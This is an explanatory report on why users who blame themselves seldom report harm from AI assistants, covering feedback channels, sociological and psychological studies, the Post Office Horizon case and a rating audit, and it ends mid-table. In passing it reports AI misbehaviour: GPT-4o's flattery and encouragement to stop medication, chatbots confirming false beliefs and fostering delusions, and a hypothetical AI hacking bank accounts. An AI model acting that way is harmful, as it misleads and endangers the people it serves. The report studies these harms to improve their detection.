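# Detecting AI harms that users blame on themselves and do not report

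## How a harm fails to become a report

After release, developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn about the harm their products do largely from users, who submit ratings, file reports inside the product, write to support staff or lodge formal complaints. Nearly everything that comes through these feedback channels starts with someone deciding that the assistant was at fault. But some people who are harmed attribute the damage to a failing of their own (self-blame), so they see nothing to report.

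Suppose a student spends five months preparing for a statistics exam with an AI assistant as her tutor. She pastes in each homework problem, the assistant writes out a clear solution, and she follows every line. Now and then she clicks thumbs up. In the exam, without the assistant, she cannot start most of the problems, and she fails. She concludes that she is bad at statistics and drops the subject. She might have failed however she studied, but suppose she would have passed with a tutor that made her try each problem first. The assistant's developer has five months of friendly conversations and a handful of positive ratings. How many students like her are there, and how could anyone find them?

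### What the channels record

The most familiar feedback channel is the thumbs up or thumbs down button under a response. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback on those features. The rest typically offered a two-way vote, often followed by a list of preset reasons, a text box, or both. Many let users comment on a single text response. Far fewer let them comment on a whole chat, and no single response shows the student's problem, because each solution was correct.

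Developers differ in what they keep with a rating. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire conversation around a rating for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it means Anthropic cannot tell from a rating how one learner fared over five months.

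Users often have to go through the thumbs rating buttons to report a harm. In ChatGPT, a user taps thumbs down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI says its reporting routes are for content that may violate its terms of use or the law. Someone who wants to say "I learned nothing from this" will struggle to recognise that as a safety or legal concern.

| Channel | What the user has to do | What the developer gets |
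|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | Click under a response | A vote, sometimes with a reason, a comment or the surrounding conversation |
| In-product report | Find the option and choose a category | A flagged message or conversation, usually as a suspected breach of rules or law |
| Web form or safety email | Leave the chat and describe the problem | A written account, perhaps with a link |
| Support message | Contact the company and ask for help | The user's own account of what went wrong |
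| Formal complaint | Persuade an authority or a court that the matter is within its remit | A demand for an answer, often long after the event |

Official incident reporting has much higher thresholds. Anyone can report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office, Cal OES, through the portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the reporter to explain why the incident qualifies. The definition in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) begins with unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which is far more serious than a failed exam. The EU's AI Act places the duty to report on companies that provide high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that obligations for many of these systems now take effect in December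 2027. Even then, the deadline for reporting a serious incident, normally 15 days, runs from when the provider becomes aware of it, and a provider that relies on complaints to learn of incidents will miss those that users don't report.

Developers have some ways to detect harm that don't depend on user reports. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that scan prompts and responses for material that may be harmful or break its usage policies. These tools would probably not flag a correct solution to a statistics problem, because it fits neither description.

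### Naming, blaming, claiming

Four things must happen before the failed exam leads to a usable report. The student has to notice that something has harmed her, attribute the harm to the assistant, and decide to tell someone who could act on it. The developer then has to record her message as a harm rather than as a complaint about tone or formatting.

In the sociology of law, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) asked why so few injuries become legal disputes. Their paper, *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divides the path into three stages: naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is saying to oneself that an experience has been injurious. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years; asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they began to see their condition as a problem. Blaming turns the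 injury into a grievance, which requires the injured person to hold *another* person or organisation at fault and believe that something might be done about it. Claiming is voicing the grievance to whoever is responsible and asking for a remedy. They wrote that most injuries drop out early in this process, before any institution hears of them.

On this definition, someone who blames herself never has a grievance. Felstiner and colleagues drew on attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain events, to argue that people who blame themselves are also less likely to see an experience as an injury and, if they do, less likely to complain about it. The article proposes a framework and reports no new measurements, so this argument is better read as a well-motivated prediction than as a finding. Felstiner and colleagues also cited a tentative hypothesis from earlier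 research that a culture which prizes individual competence makes it hard for people to admit they have been injured. A student who thinks "I should have been able to do this" fits this hypothesis well.

The steps need not run in one direction. Ole Hammerslev and colleagues reviewed 572 articles that use or cite the framework for *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, and they stress the influence of institutions, culture and the people with whom someone discusses a problem. The student might change her mind a year later, when a classmate describes the same experience with the same tutor. A developer can also push someone backwards. One user of Replika, a companion app, told the interviewers for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) that a moderator had answered a report with a "wall of legalese" and suggested that the user had probably tried to jailbreak the system,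 or trick it into breaking its rules. That user had already got through naming, blaming and claiming, but the reply shifted the blame back to the user and so returned them to the blaming step, where most people's reports fail.

Even a polite developer can lose a report at the recording step. In the products that Frik and colleagues inspected, the preset feedback reasons always covered the quality of the output, such as its relevance or accuracy, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. They also tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, who imagined various problems with the site's AI features. Some who imagined a serious problem skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and looked for another way to report it, particularly if they thought the buttons were for voting. We can't estimate how often this happens with chat assistants from 13 people imagining problems on a shopping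 site, but the buttons seem easy to misread in any product.

Sometimes every step goes well. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users absurdly and encouraged some to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on social media, and the company withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that this fault was unusually easy to share because it seemed to affect everybody and a single screenshot could be both alarming and funny. Users were also unlikely to blame themselves for the flattery. The paper proposes a standing system that would pool individual reports and look for patterns, to find problems that are less likely to go viral. This would improve the last two steps, but the system relies on reports from people who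 believe an AI has harmed them, so it would still miss the statistics student's case.

Harm that builds slowly is hard even to notice. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents from public databases, warns that gradual harms, such as dependency, rarely produce a distinct event that anyone could report.

### The arithmetic

Because each step passes on only some of the people who reached it, the shares multiply:

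expected reports = people harmed × share who notice × share of those who blame the assistant × share of those who report

Each share is a fraction of the cases that passed the previous step. The formula gives the number of reports sent. If the developer misfiles some of them, multiplying by the share filed correctly lowers the total further.

In an invented case, an assistant harms 10,000 people, 60% of them notice the damage, and 5% of those who blame the assistant report it. The table varies the other inputs.

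| Invented scenario | Notice | Blame the assistant | Report | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half blame the assistant | 6,000 | 3,000 | 5% | 150 |
| Few blame the assistant | 6,000 | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| Few blame it, reporting rate doubled | 6,000 | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Few blame it, reporting rate tripled | 6,000 | 300 | 15% | 45 |
| Few blame it, and all of them report | 6,000 | 300 | 100% | 300 |

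Suppose two harms each affect 10,000 people and differ only in whom those people blame. The harm they blame on the AI produces 150 reports, and the harm they blame on themselves produces 15. If the developer has studied only the first harm and applies its ratio of reports to people affected to the second, it will estimate that 15 reports mean 1,000 people and give the problem a tenth of the attention it deserves.

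A better report button raises only the last share, the proportion of people who blame the assistant and then report the harm. A redesign that doubled or tripled this rate would be a good result, but it would raise the number of reports only from 15 to 30 or 45. Even if everyone who blamed the assistant used the button, there would be 300 reports, and 9,700 of the 10,000 harms would still be unreported. Felstiner and colleagues had the same worry about programmes that made courts cheaper and simpler to use. They suspected that these reforms mainly helped people who had already turned their injury into a dispute.

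The example probably overestimates the number of reports because it holds noticing at 60% in every row. If self-blame also keeps people from recognizing the damage, the share who notice it falls along with the share who blame the assistant. With 40% noticing and 5% blaming the assistant, the 15 reports become 10.

### Unawareness, indifference and shame

A developer can't tell from the absence of a report why a user didn't send one, and self-blame is only one possible reason. Other students using the same AI tutor might not report a harm even if they don't blame themselves for it.

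One student passes because the exam happened to be easy, and never finds out how little she learned from the AI tutor. She is unaware of the harm because she lacks information about her own outcome, which a proper test of her knowledge would supply. If asked to rate the tutor, she would sincerely give it a thumbs up.

Another student is certain that the tutor let him down, but he installs a different one instead of reporting it. He is indifferent, or at least thinks reporting is not worth the trouble. Report buttons are made for this case. A shorter form would help, and so would some sign that somebody reads the reports. Several eBay users whom Frik and colleagues interviewed saw the value of feedback but doubted that product teams would look at theirs.

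A student who also blames the tutor may keep quiet out of shame if reporting the harm would mean admitting that he had the tutor do his coursework. He needs privacy, and it may help him to hear that others were in the same position. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme in which a woman told how she had won damages from the police after a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women rang the station with similar stories. Felstiner and colleagues interpret this as shame turning into outrage. That is plausible, but some of the callers may have half blamed themselves until that evening. Shame and self-blame overlap in practice, and an anecdote can't show which of them kept the callers quiet.

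These remedies do little for the student who thinks she is bad at statistics. She already knows that she failed, so telling her the result adds nothing. A shorter form does not help because she has no complaint to make, and confidentiality does not help because she does not think the developer had anything to do with her failure. Either she needs evidence about the tutor's part in what happened, or someone has to find the harm by a method that does not depend on what she thinks caused it.

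### Cause and fault

She may also be partly right to blame herself, since she let the tutor solve every problem when she could have practised. But whether she was at fault is a separate question from whether the tutor caused her failure. The tutor's causal role depends on what would have happened otherwise, whereas fault lies with whoever did less than could reasonably be expected of them.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts an incident as a cause if that particular harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. Indirect causes count too, even when a person acts between the system's error and the harm. For example, a system may misread a medical image, leading a doctor to make a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient.

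Applying the test to a group of students shows how they can truthfully blame themselves even when a tutor's design has caused harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 students all skip their practice problems. If their tutor hands over solutions, 30 of them fail, but if it asks for an attempt first, 20 fail. Each of the 30 can truthfully say "I didn't practise", yet the first tutor's design accounts for ten more failures. Interviewing the 30 would not reveal this. Detecting it requires comparing the two tutors, as randomised trials of AI tutors do.

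People tend to judge who caused a harm and who is to blame for it in the same way. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, and the system hacked bank accounts. On average they rated the AI at 80 for causing the losses and the user at 42. The ratings for blame were almost the same, at 78 and 45. These participants were bystanders judging an obvious crime, so their ratings are weak evidence of how a student judges herself, but if she reasons the same way, accepting the blame will lead her to discount the tutor as a cause. Outsiders might well blame her too. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) found fault with the human in every scenario of an AI system behaving badly, and the more experienced users often attributed the behavior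 to poor prompting.

Reporting rules can contain the same confusion. The European Commission's draft excludes incidents that are due to users' "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors", but keeps those that arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Whether an incident is covered can therefore depend on what the provider should have foreseen, and students asking an AI tutor for the answers is highly foreseeable. The EU's medical device law, which the draft quotes for comparison, is more explicit. Its definition of an incident includes user errors that stem from the device's ergonomic features, so a nurse's error caused by an infusion pump's poor layout can count as an incident.

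The "people harmed" in the formula should likewise include everyone who would have been better off if the assistant had behaved differently, even if they made mistakes themselves. A developer that excludes people who "used it wrong" before counting will get a much smaller number and will miss the statistics student.

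## Judging which harms users will blame on themselves

Users will blame an assistant for some harms far more readily than for others. If an assistant deletes a folder of photographs, the owner knows at once what caused the loss. A student who fails an exam after studying with an assistant has several possible explanations, and she may blame herself. A developer who could predict which harms users will blame on themselves would know where a low number of complaints is only weak evidence that few users were harmed.

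In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people choose between such explanations roughly as a statistician would, by looking at which things tend to occur together. When someone fails with a product, the person looks like the cause if others manage well with it, the person has always had trouble with similar products, and the failure keeps happening. If everybody fails with it, the product looks like the cause instead.

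The information available to the statistics student would mislead her into blaming herself. She can see classmates who passed, and she may remember finding mathematics hard at school, but she can't see how the tutor's other users did in their exams. By contrast, people who used the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 could see strangers posting the same absurd replies, which was strong evidence that they hadn't caused the problem themselves. Kelley described an idealised reasoner, so his model is more useful for guessing where self-blame will occur than how much of it there will be.

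### When software fails and the user feels at fault

Speech recognition is a useful test because researchers have established independently that the software is often to blame. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier test of systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, in which error rates for African American speakers were up to twice those for white speakers. Black users whose phones keep misrecognizing their speech therefore have good reason to blame the phone, and the question is whether they blame it or themselves.

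In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) asked 215 speakers of under-served American dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson whether voice technology had excluded them culturally, ethnically or racially. Just over half (53.5%) said it had, yet Liang and Wassink report that many participants also took the failures as a personal inadequacy. A Navajo speaker in Tucson described voice technology as something not made for Native people, but also said "It's my problem that this thing's not working". The thought that the system might need fixing "never entered" this person's mind while using it.

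Liang and Wassink don't count the people who blamed themselves. Their closest figure is the 27.4% who ticked self-consciousness about their speech in a list of difficulties, but a person can feel self-conscious and still be sure the machine is at fault.

Their interviews do suggest why the same failure leads people to different conclusions. Another Tucson participant believed that most people had no trouble and wondered "why am I the only one struggling with this". An Atlanta participant had also watched others use the technology without difficulty, but noticed that they were not people of colour and concluded that it doesn't work for bilingual people of colour. Seeing others succeed can make self-blame worse, but it seems to help to know who else is having trouble.

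Mengesha and colleagues found much less self-blame. They asked 30 African American users to keep a video diary about using voice technology for two weeks. When asked what they attributed the errors to, five participants (17%) named the way they had spoken, such as speaking too fast. Most named the technology, usually because its makers hadn't designed it for accents, slang or their speech patterns. This result is striking because the researchers had recruited only people who believed that errors happened because of the way they spoke. Nearly all participants accepted that their speech contributed to the errors, but most still blamed the designers.

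These results may differ because the groups differed, and 30 people are too few to settle a percentage. The timing of the question may also matter. The Tucson speaker described a reflex in the moment of failure, whereas the diary study invited people to reflect on a problem that clearly interested the researchers. If self-blame is often a first reaction that fades on reflection, report buttons are likely to miss these harms because they depend on what people think in the moment, and asking users later may catch more of them. Three quarters of Liang and Wassink's participants were willing to give voice samples to improve the systems, so resentment wasn't keeping them from helping.

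A developer also couldn't have told from users' behaviour whom they blamed, because 28 of the 30 diarists had changed how they spoke to get better results, regardless of where they placed the blame.

The most direct evidence for chat assistants comes from *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana, 2024). The researchers gave 16 people tasks in PowerPoint and Excel, such as building an animated project timeline, and two assistants based on GPT-4. One was a plain imitation of ChatGPT. The other, SoftAIBot, could look up the software's documentation and suggested better prompts. Both sometimes gave wrong instructions. When one participant asked how to move a shape back and forth, the plain assistant sent them to a "Zigzag" menu option that PowerPoint doesn't have.

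No participant finished a task, and on average they completed 35% to 55% of the steps, depending on the program and the assistant. Khurana and colleagues observed that participants were "quick to blame themselves" when they couldn't apply the instructions, and that they attributed the failure to their own unfamiliarity with the software. One thought the assistant's steps might well be right and that the problem was using Excel too rarely. Ten of the 16 couldn't match instructions the assistant had invented to the real menus, and felt it was up to them to make the instructions work. Only three recognised that such assistants don't always give factual information.

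Participants also blamed their wording. Eleven struggled to describe what they wanted because they didn't know the software's terms, and one of them could not tell whether the prompt, the computer or the solution was wrong. Users have trouble telling these causes apart because a bad prompt, a bad answer and a mistake in following a good answer all leave the slide unfinished.

Participants' ratings are this research's closest evidence on what happens to feedback. For the PowerPoint tasks, experts scored the plain assistant's help as 37.5% accurate, yet eight of the 16 participants considered it accurate. For SoftAIBot, the experts' score was 64.4%, and 12 participants considered it accurate. A developer with only the participants' ratings would have thought things were going reasonably well. Khurana and colleagues didn't check whether the people who blamed themselves were also the ones who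 gave good ratings, so the study doesn't prove that self-blame inflated the ratings. Some participants couldn't recognise a wrong answer, which may also explain them. But the study does show failed tasks, self-blame and favourable ratings in the same small group, using a kind of assistant that millions of people already had. Later models make fewer such mistakes, but that doesn't make it easier to tell whether a given mistake was the model's or the user's.

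### Evidence that machines reduce self-blame

An experiment in *Following wrong suggestions* (Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri, 2019) suggests the opposite. Online participants imagined going to a shop for a particular phone, accepting a recommendation for a different model at the same price, and later realising that their first choice would have suited them better. The recommendation came from either a clerk or an algorithm-based website. On a ten-point scale, participants rated their own responsibility for the choice at 8.4 on average after following the clerk and 6.6 after following the website. When they imagined looking back after a year, the averages were 8.1 and 6.4.

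The evidence for these differences is weak. Beretta and colleagues recruited 85 participants but excluded more than half for missing, inconsistent or slow answers, which left 38. The first difference could easily be chance (p = 0.09). The second only just passes the usual threshold (p = 0.04), and it was one of at least eight comparisons. They found no difference in regret, disappointment or guilt.

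Even at face value, the result supports only limited conclusions about assistants. People who followed a website's advice still accepted a good deal of responsibility, 6.6 out of ten on average. Their answers also varied about twice as much as those in the clerk group, so some probably took almost all the responsibility and others very little. The comparison is also between a machine and a human adviser. A user may blame herself less when an assistant misleads her than when a teacher does, but still enough that she doesn't report it.

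The phone story also differs from the PowerPoint tasks in two ways that should make people blame the machine more. First, participants were told that the other phone would have been better. Real users seldom learn what would have happened if they had ignored the advice, and the statistics student never will. Second, the customer only had to buy the phone the website named, whereas Khurana's participants had to write the request, interpret the answer and carry it out, so their own actions came between the advice and the failure.

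Together, these studies suggest that people more readily blame a machine when it gives them a finished decision and they can see the better alternative, and more readily blame themselves when they share the work and can't tell where it went wrong. Nobody has tested this directly by varying how much of the task the user does. The experiment would be inexpensive for a developer to run.

### Shame and delusion

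Some users feel at fault before anything goes wrong because they are ashamed of relying on AI. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) studies people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns who turn to chatbots for support. Its coding scheme has a category for users who call themselves weak or pathetic for needing this help, separate from the fear of what other people think. One participant felt "less than human" for having to talk to AI about feelings, but also credited AI with keeping them alive. This participant was not describing a harm, but someone who feels this way and gets worse could blame their own weakness instead of the assistant.

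There is little evidence that people who come out of delusions they developed with a chatbot blame themselves heavily. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, interviewed nine people at Stanford who had been through such episodes. Their poster quotes the words "Stupid" and "I was just wrong" without the sentences around them. Both could express self-blame, but anyone giving up a false belief might also say "I was just wrong". Other quotations fault the chatbot, for example for "planting seeds of grandiosity". The nine came from an online community of people with similar experiences, where they had probably heard many times that the chatbots were at fault.

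During the delusion itself, unawareness is more likely than self-blame to keep people from reporting harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts collected by a support group, 95 from affected people and 90 mostly from their relatives and partners. About 22% of the first-hand accounts described a loss of insight, compared with about 60% of the second-hand ones. Morrin and colleagues note that people who have lost insight may not recognise or report it, but that relatives may also write in about more severe cases. Everyone in the sample had gone to a website for reporting harm from AI, so the accounts can't show how many others blame themselves and never look for such a site.

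### What onlookers can tell us

Researchers have collected far more judgements from people reading about AI harms than from people who suffered them. In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues published an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each read two of four stories (about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data) and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story.

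Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 cases where a juror had blamed the AI, the juror moved some of its share to the victim or the user instead of giving all of it to the company. Part of this is arithmetic, since the shares had to add up to 100 and a juror might scale up the others in proportion. In 26 of 95 cases, the victim or user took on more fault than this scaling would explain.

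*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found in three studies with 1,153 participants that people's willingness to blame an AI system depended mostly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. If users reason the same way when they are harmed, someone who thinks of an assistant as a mere tool, and never thinks about the company behind it, has nobody left to blame but herself. The paper's findings on blame for "users" are less relevant here, because the users in its scenarios deploy the system rather than being harmed by it.

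People also seem to blame the user less when an AI system visibly malfunctions. Of the 28 people interviewed for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, 25 condemned a system that gave plainly illogical advice on structuring a paper, and this was one of the scenarios in which they blamed the user least. In another scenario, a system revealed that it had long been using someone's chats to improve itself and its profits. Only six called this behaviour bad, and five said the user should have known better. An assistant that does what people expect, such as solving the problem a student pastes in, looks more like the second system than the first.

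None of these studies measures the share of real victims who blame the assistant. Jurors and interviewees read the whole story in a few minutes, including the part the AI played, which a victim may never discover. They were asked to assign fault, which many victims never deliberately do. They had no money, grade or reputation at stake, and nothing to be ashamed of. If a developer put the jurors' 36% into the formula for expected reports, the result could be too high or too low, because victims may be harder on themselves than strangers are, or may protect their self-esteem by blaming somebody else.

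### The Post Office Horizon case

From 1999 the British Post Office installed Fujitsu's accounting system, Horizon, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran most of the branches as self-employed contractors, entered their sales and payments, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a branch held less, it had a shortfall. Over many years, bugs in Horizon harmed sub-postmasters by creating shortfalls where no money was missing.

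A sub-postmaster had little chance of finding out which kind of shortfall it was. The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office expected them to cover any shortfall they couldn't explain. Many did, using savings or borrowed money. Others signed off accounts that hid the shortfall so they could keep trading, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

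Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, described ringing the Post Office's helpline for such problems about a shortfall and seeing the sum double as she followed the instructions. She and many others recalled being told that nobody else was having these problems. This was untrue, and it was damaging because, on Kelley's model, a sub-postmaster who believed it had good reason to conclude that the fault was in their own branch.

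Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. The victims found one another slowly. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them. That year Alan Bates, who had lost his Llandudno branch after refusing to accept liability for shortfalls, helped found a campaign group. He and 554 others sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions.

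A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams then heard from sub-postmasters about the years they had spent doubting themselves. It also commissioned a YouGov survey, published in 2024, in which most of the serving sub-postmasters who replied said they had experienced unexplained discrepancies since 2020. Horizon had changed a good deal by then, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so we can't use the survey to estimate how common false shortfalls were in 2005. It does show how much a supplier can learn by asking everyone the same question instead of waiting for each person to ring up.

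Self-blame was only part of the Horizon case. Bates suspected the system early on. Others paid because the contract seemed to require it, or because they feared losing their shop or going to prison, and nobody can now separate these motives from honest self-doubt. Whatever the motive, a repaid shortfall looked to the Post Office like a debt that someone had owed and settled, so each silent payment made the system seem more reliable.

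### A checklist of predictors

A developer can ask the following questions about a possible harm before looking at how many people have complained of it.

| Predictor | Question to ask | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed damage | Does the harm appear long after the conversations that contributed to it? | Mostly reasoning: gradual harms seldom produce an event to report |
| Joint production | Does the user have to write, interpret or carry out part of the work? | Khurana and colleagues |
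| Stigma | Would the user be ashamed of having relied on AI for this? | *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* |
| A culture of "poor prompting" | Do guides, forums or support staff treat bad results as the user's mistake? | *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* |
| No view of other users' outcomes | Is it hard for users to find out that others had the same result? | Liang and Wassink; Horizon |
| A supplier that denies fault | Does the company tell people who complain that the product works? | Horizon |

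Of the predictors, delay has the weakest support. In the phone experiment, imagining the purchase a year later barely changed how responsible people felt, though imagining a year is very different from living through one. No one has worked out how the predictors combine, so the number of yes answers can't be converted into a probability.

The checklist is still good enough for sorting harms. The deleted photographs score almost nothing because the loss is immediate, the assistant caused it alone, and the owner has no reason to be ashamed. If few people complain about deleted photographs, that is some evidence that few have lost any. The statistics student's failure came later, and both she and the tutor contributed to it. She may be embarrassed by how much she used the tutor, and she can't see how its other users did. For a harm like hers, a developer should treat a lack of complaints as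 no evidence either way.

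## Testing what ratings and complaints can detect

A developer can test whether ratings detect a particular harm by finding harmful conversations with a method that ignores what users thought of them, then checking how users rated those conversations. If the harmful conversations were no more likely to get a thumbs down than the rest, ratings can't detect that harm, however many the developer collects.

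This audit only works on rated conversations, and most people never rate one, so it helps to know first how much feedback there is and who gives it.

### How much feedback there is

Published figures range from one message in a thousand to almost half of conversations with more than one turn, mainly because researchers count different things.

The high figures come from counting the feedback people type in chats. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) used an automated method to search the first 1,000 conversations with more than one turn in each of two public collections, and found feedback in 454 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 485 from WildChat. *WildFeedback* (2024) also used WildChat but found feedback in only 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations. Its method looked for messages that express satisfaction ("thank you") or dissatisfaction ("revise it"). The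 first 1,000 conversations may be unusual, but the nearly fourfold gap within WildChat probably has more to do with how each method distinguishes feedback from an ordinary follow-up request. Annotators for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) used an even broader definition and found roughly 200 pieces of feedback in 34 WildChat conversations.

*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a much lower figure from WildFeedback, just under 4% (38,992 of about a million conversations). That is a share of all conversations, including the many with only one user message, which could not contain a written reaction to the answer.

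These figures don't include clicks on rating buttons, which are rarer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant inside Google's own editor for nine weeks. They clicked thumbs up or down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%). A language model found signs of pleasure or annoyance in their prompts in about 8% of turns. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's public chatbot get a heart, which users give by pressing and holding a response. Professional programmers and chatbot users may well differ from people using an AI tutor, but the tutor's developer should expect no clicks in the great majority of conversations.

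The people who click are not a random sample, and the direction of the bias seems to vary between products. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployment where 34% of ratings were positive, although they put the true share of good interactions at 83%. They attribute the gap to dissatisfied users being more likely to rate. Their correction sorts conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights the topics by their share of all traffic. It also requires rough estimates of how often users give a thumbs up and how heavily thumbs down outnumber them. In simulations on a public dataset, the corrected estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the raw ratings.

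A developer could use this correction to measure how satisfied its users are, but not to find the statistics student. Morandi and Viswanathan define a good interaction as one that a person would rate satisfactory. Even a perfect correction therefore recovers only the ratings that silent users would have given, and the student would have given a thumbs up.

*Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, also raises the concern that some groups rate more often or more harshly than others. It supplements the ratings by asking a language model whether Copilot completed the user's task in each conversation. This is an improvement because it doesn't depend on the user's opinion, but it would still miss the harm to the student. The student's task in each conversation was to get a homework problem solved, and the tutor completed it every time.

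### Why people who notice a problem don't say so

*Feedback by Design* investigates why people give assistants so little useful feedback. The researchers interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used assistants for complex work, and identified four barriers.

The barrier of common ground arises when the assistant drifts from the user's goal, and the user gives up on correcting it and starts a new chat or does the job alone. The barrier of verifiability arises when checking an answer takes so much effort that people skip it. The barrier of communication arises when users can tell that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the assistant doesn't ask. The barrier of informativeness is a mismatch in detail, where the assistant leaves out things the user wanted or changes things nobody asked it to, and the user replies with little more than "try again".

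Some of the less experienced participants faced a simpler obstacle, which was that they didn't know they could give feedback at all.

The researchers then built a chat assistant with tools for overcoming these barriers. For example, users could comment on highlighted passages or open a side panel to answer the model's questions about what they wanted changed. Twenty people did one writing task with this system and one with ChatGPT. *Feedback by Design* reports that they gave better and more frequent feedback with the new tools.

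These results are about messages that tell an assistant how to fix its answer, and reporting a problem to the developer takes even more effort. Three of the four barriers affect people who already know that something is wrong with the answer, so removing them would help with the last step from harm to report. Verifiability matters earlier, because someone who never checks an answer won't notice that it was bad. The communication barrier could lead people to blame themselves, though self-blame isn't one of the four. One participant knew what they wanted but lacked "the right adjectives". Similarly, in Khurana and colleagues' PowerPoint and Excel tasks, people who couldn't describe what they wanted started to suspect their own wording.

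The design of feedback features also affects what they detect. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it asked for feedback that would reveal harmful outputs and new risks. For *Constraining Participation* (2024), Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 users in May 2023 and analysed ChatGPT's feedback features. They concluded that the interface encouraged quick, individual comments on performance and discouraged users from discussing problems with each other. Users who rate alone don't find out that others had the same bad result, so they are more likely to blame themselves.

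### How users rated potentially harmful conversations

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026; a different Sharma) is the fullest audit so far. It looks for conversations in which Claude might have "disempowered" someone, meaning that the person's beliefs became less accurate, their value judgements stopped being their own, or their actions no longer fit their values. For instance, Claude might confirm that a user's neighbours are spying on them, declare a user's partner toxic, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

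A transcript seldom reveals what happened to the user afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. They took about 1.5 million random conversations from one week in December 2025 and processed them in four steps:

1. A small, cheap model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical help, along with those where the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233.
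2. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of harm. It also rated circumstances that might make harm more likely, such as emotional dependence on Claude.
3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the model looked for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.
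4. The model described the behaviour in each conversation, and software grouped similar descriptions and summarised the groups, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

To validate the severity ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, making 350 judgements. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time, though that second test is lenient on a four-level scale. The first step also discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full analysis would have rated moderate or severe. The checks on actual harm were much less thorough. The researchers adjusted their instructions until the model agreed with them on a handful of real cases of false belief and regretted action, and they found no real case of distorted values to test it on.

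Severe potential for harm was rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, it appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Signs of actual harm appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. But an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

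Sharma and colleagues applied the same analysis to a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. The positivity rate, the share of these conversations that users gave a thumbs up, was 79.8%.

| Type of conversation | Positivity rate compared with 79.8% |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms | Higher |
| Signs that the user adopted a false belief | Higher |
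| Signs that the user regretted an action | Much lower |
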